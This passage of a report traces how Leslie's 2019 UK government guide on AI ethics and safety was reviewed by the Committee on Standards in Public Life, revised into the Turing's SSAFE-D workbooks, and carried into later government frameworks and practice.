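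The Committee considered the SUM Values a good starting point for officials deciding whether to introduce AI at all, since several contributors had warned of public bodies taking up a "shiny new tool" without thinking about its long-term effects. It called the FAST Track Principles "clear, actionable and appropriate". Many contributors wanted a single "Super-Code" of AI ethics, and the Committee thought these four principles could provide it if officials shortened their descriptions and promoted the principles outside the AI Guide. The Committee also praised the PBG Framework, because the Committee's own main conclusion was that high standards come from good governance.

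The Committee was less satisfied with the guide as a practical tool, finding the full text too long and too technical for the leaders of a council, school or police force. They would need AI policy specialists to oversee the work, and many public bodies had none. The Committee concluded that the guide would work better as a source for sector-specific guidance. It cited the health department's code of conduct for data-driven technology as a good example of such guidance.

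Part of this criticism depends on who the guide was for. The Committee assumed it was for the senior leaders who set governance, and officials had said much the same in their print edition two weeks earlier. But Leslie wrote for managers of digital projects, who have a technical team to ask. A delivery lead in a small council may have no such team, so the criticism also holds for many of his intended readers.

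The Committee also counted three sets of ethical principles that UK government bodies endorsed: Leslie's, the Data Ethics Framework's, and those of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Leslie's were supposed to supplement the framework, but the Committee could not tell how the two worked together in practice. It worried about "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks whichever principles best justify what it already does. It asked the government to say which principles had authority, make the AI Guide easier to use, and promote it.

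The Committee went further than Leslie on enforcement. Leslie advised teams to publish their assessments, but a team that ignores this advice faces no penalty. The Committee pointed out that guidance is not binding and recommended that AI impact assessments become mandatory and public.

### Emma Carmel's objection

Some contributors questioned whether the Office for AI and GDS should be issuing the guidance. Emma Carmel, who works on social policy at the University of Bath, told the Committee that the Office for AI was also responsible for promoting AI technologies and industries, "and so has a conflicting interest". GDS's job was to support digital government. She doubted that either had the capacity or remit to supervise the ethics of automated decisions consistently, including outside central government.

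The Committee called the concern valid but replied that both bodies had shown a commitment to ethics as well as adoption. It cited the AI Guide, which presents AI as a tool for specific problems, not a universal solution.

This is a reasonable but incomplete answer to the charge of a conflict of interest. GDS and the Office for AI wrote the chapters that warn against unnecessary AI, so they were willing to discourage some projects. But in their summary they cut Leslie's advice on public consultation and softened his wording on the priority of ethics. They may only have been saving space, but we would expect changes like these if Carmel's argument were right. The Committee did not answer her point about capacity and remit, and its finding that public bodies were not yet widely using the guidance gives that point some support.

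### The government's response

The government took 15 months to reply. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021), dated 19 May, ministers agreed that the number and variety of principles "may lead to confusion". They also acknowledged that officials needed to do more to keep the guidance on data and AI ethics "relevant, up to date, and user-centred".

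They explained that each set of principles had its own history and purpose, and sorted the sets into international norms, procurement and ethics, but did not choose between them. They named three texts as default guidance for officials: the Data Ethics Framework, the AI Guide and the *Open Government Playbook*, on transparency and public participation in policymaking. They also pointed to a new web page, *Data ethics and AI guidance landscape*.

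As of September 2026, that UK Government page lists 13 resources, from the OECD principles to the Treasury's handbook on evaluation. It usefully gives the creator and audience of each, but does not rank them or explain how they fit together. The Committee had complained that three sets of principles were confusing, so a longer list was unlikely to help much.

Ministers did not commit to mandatory impact assessments either. They referred to the 2020 edition of the Data Ethics Framework, which includes questions with a simple scoring system to show where a project needs more work.

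The Committee tried again in July 2023, when its chair, Evans (2023), wrote to the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, to ask about progress on all eight recommendations to government. The reply, *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology input to the Committee on Standards* (2024), covers regulators, transparency and procurement, but leaves out the recommendation on principles and guidance and does not mention the AI Guide. The omission is odd, because by then Leslie's team had spent two years revising his text, partly with government money.

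### The workbooks

The workbook that Leslie promised in 2019 took about four years and became a series of eight workbooks. In the introductory volume, *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) trace the revision to the 2021 National AI Strategy, which made updating and expanding the original guidance a "key action". They did the work between 2021 and 2023.

According to the workbook, the Office for AI and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the revision, and several public bodies helped. But the Alan Turing Institute says on the programme's website that its Public Policy Programme "exclusively" supported the work. The website's wording closely follows Leslie's 2019 funding statement, so someone probably copied it from the earlier guide. The workbook's account is more specific, with grant numbers for the research council's money,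 and is more likely to be right. If so, the government helped to pay for the revision, although it does not seem to have paid for the original.

Leslie and colleagues kept the SUM Values and the PBG Framework but replaced the four FAST Track Principles with six SSAFE-D Principles: sustainability, safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. Safety, which had been part of sustainability in 2019, became a separate principle. Explainability replaced transparency, and openness about how a team did its work moved under accountability. Data stewardship was a new principle covering the quality of the data at the start and what happens to it over the life of a project, although Leslie had already covered much of this under data fairness and the Dataset Factsheet.

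They also dropped Minsky's definition of AI and instead defined an AI system by its role, as one that uses statistical or other mathematical methods to do tasks associated with human intelligence, and that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". This fits the ethical argument better, because the guide was always about who is accountable for a judgement once a computer has a part in it.

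Most of the workbooks apply one principle to one field. The fairness workbook uses examples from healthcare, explainability from social care, accountability from education, safety from transport and data stewardship from policing. Sustainability has two workbooks, both on urban planning. The case studies reflect the ways public bodies use AI but do not describe actual projects. The workbooks partly provide the sector guidance that the Committee wanted, but they are still a general course with examples from particular fields.

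The audience has changed more than the content. The workbooks are for civil servants in training rather than project managers, and some of these civil servants act as "AI Ethics Champions" who run workshops for colleagues. Each workbook has a version for participants and one with notes for the session leader. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law, helped test the activities.

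This is a sensible response to the complaint that the guide was too hard, since people can learn difficult material more easily in a group with someone to explain it. But the material is no shorter, with more than 60 pages in the introductory workbook alone, and a public body also has to find someone to lead the workshops. A small council without AI specialists would struggle with that, as it would have with the original guide.

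### A version for the Department for Business and Trade

In October 2023 the Alan Turing Institute completed a version of the guidance for the Department for Business and Trade. *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023) adapts the PBG Framework and uses the SSAFE-D Principles. The department wanted clearer control over AI after advice from the Government Internal Audit Agency, and because of the rapid progress of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its digital director, Jason Kitcat, wrote in the foreword that such systems were much harder to understand than earlier techniques.

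The intended readers include the department's developers, buyers and users of AI, and anyone making strategic decisions about it. Including buyers matters because a department is more likely to buy a large language model than to build one. The Turing supplied a procurement tool, a risk assessment worksheet, a self-assessment for bias, and templates for the process log and the data factsheet. The document has over 160 pages with its appendices, which makes it much longer than the guide that the Committee had found too long.

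### The AI Playbook and the Data and AI Ethics Framework

On 10 February 2025 the UK Government (2025) published the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government*, a general manual on choosing, buying, building and using AI. It covers many of the same topics as the AI Guide, but officials present it as an expansion of their *Generative AI Framework* of January 2024. It has ten principles, such as "You use the right tool for the job", but does not adopt either the SUM Values or the FAST Track Principles as a set. Officials thank the Turing, among other academic institutes, for its support.

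The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* of 18 December 2025 succeeds the Data Ethics Framework. Its section on safety refers readers to the full text of Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, six and a half years after the guide was published, and to the workbook *AI Safety in Practice*.

The officials also use several of Leslie's ideas without naming him. They tell teams to keep a "process log", suggest a data set factsheet and, like him, give accuracy, reliability, security and robustness as the four technical objectives of a safe system. These terms are not his alone, but some of them probably came from him, since his guide is among the references.

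The seven principles overlap with his only in part:

| FAST Track Principles, 2019 | SSAFE-D Principles, 2023 | Data and AI Ethics Framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness | Fairness |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |
| Transparency | Explainability | Transparency |
| Sustainability, including safety | Sustainability; safety | Safety; societal impact; environmental sustainability |
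| No separate principle | Data stewardship | Privacy |

On some questions the UK Government gives more help than Leslie did. He left the choice of fairness measure to the team, whereas the framework suggests that equal error rates between groups may matter most for a system that flags fraudulent claims, and proportional access for one that controls access to grants. It also suggests ways to resolve conflicts between principles, such as consulting the communities affected and checking human rights law. Central government departments, and other national bodies that deal with the public, must now publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions.

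The framework also shows where the 2019 text is dated. Officials now warn that LIME and SHAP, the guide's two tools for explaining predictions, may not work for large language models, whose outputs can be impossible to explain fully. They still recommend deciding how much explanation a project needs before choosing a technique, as he did. Teams using chatbots will therefore need newer guidance, although most of his advice on explanation still applies to decision trees and regression models.

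### The guide's standing in late 2026

Neither of the new documents formally replaces the AI Guide, since officials describe each as the successor to something else. But the AI Guide seems to have little place beside them. The UK Government's 2025 framework ends with a list of further resources that includes the AI Playbook, the 2020 guidelines on buying AI and the Turing's joint guidance with the Information Commissioner's Office, but not the AI Guide. In May 2026 the Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards*, a list of approved guidance for civil servants, recommended the AI Playbook and the new framework but mentioned neither the AI Guide nor Leslie's guide.

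The AI Guide was still on the UK Government's older list of 13 resources in September 2026, where it was dated June 2019. This is weak evidence that officials still want people to use it, because they do not appear to maintain the list. The newest entry dates from June 2020, and the list includes the 2018 edition of the Data Ethics Framework, which is two editions out of date.

The Alan Turing Institute maintains the workbooks. On the programme's website, it names Leslie as the programme's leader and Ann Borda as a co-lead. In August 2026 it still called the workbooks "living documents" there and asked for comments. It says that the 2019 guidance "was updated and expanded", so it regards the workbooks as the current version. Leslie's original remains a reference for readers who want the full argument, and officials use it that way in the 2025 framework.

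### Evidence of use

The clearest evidence of the guide's influence is in other guidance. In September 2019 the Office for AI and the World Economic Forum published draft guidelines for public bodies that buy AI. In a passage that the Committee quotes, the draft recommends the guidance on AI ethics and safety as a "useful framework" for identifying good practice among suppliers. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, the final version of June 2020 drew on the FAST and SUM principles, and officials tested it in the business department. But when the government set up an online marketplace for AI later that year, it gave the Data Ethics Framework as its example of the ethical standard that suppliers had to meet.

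There is much less evidence that project teams worked through the guide. In July 2023 the Committee asked 31 public bodies how they were governing AI, and 13 replied. Its follow-up report, also called *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, summarises their answers. The summary mentions many tools, including the Ministry of Defence's own ethical principles, the tax authority's handbook on predictive analytics, and questions about AI that the Department for Work and Pensions had added to its data protection assessments. It does not mention Leslie's guide. This does not prove that nobody had read the guide, because some of the 13 had hardly begun to use AI, and those with a guide of their own may have drawn on his.

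The Ministry of Justice told the Committee that it was working with the Turing on an ethical framework for criminal justice. By May 2026, the Government Analysis Function's list included a framework from the ministry. Sector-specific guidance written with the Turing's help is close to what the Committee had recommended in 2020, though the ministry may or may not have started from Leslie's text.

The Department for Business and Trade is the most promising case, because it had asked for its own version of the PBG Framework. Its August 2024 blog post, *How our AI governance framework is enabling responsible use of AI*, reports 28 submissions to the department's new governance process. Staff had proposed, for example, using AI to forecast global trade and to find trends in the texts of trade agreements. Every proposal received feedback, which often changed the plan and most commonly led people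 to think harder about where their data would go.

The officials do not mention the Turing or the PBG Framework, so it is unclear how much of the 2023 document survived. They describe a lighter process, with a form, checks on data protection and security, and extra scrutiny for generative AI. They had also produced an impact assessment for deciding whether to release a tool beyond its trial. None of the proposals involved automated decisions about individuals, the cases that most concerned Leslie.

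Councils seem to have been further from Leslie's method. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews, held in the summer of 2025, with 17 people who worked on AI in or around the public sector. Citing earlier research, it reports that most local authorities rely on general project management and do not use or develop dedicated ethical frameworks. The interviewees found national guidance too vague to solve local problems, and several said that council staff were using ChatGPT "secretly" or unsafely, sometimes with confidential case notes. Leslie's method starts when a team proposes a project, but an employee who pastes a family's records into a public chatbot has no project, and so no delivery lead or impact assessment.
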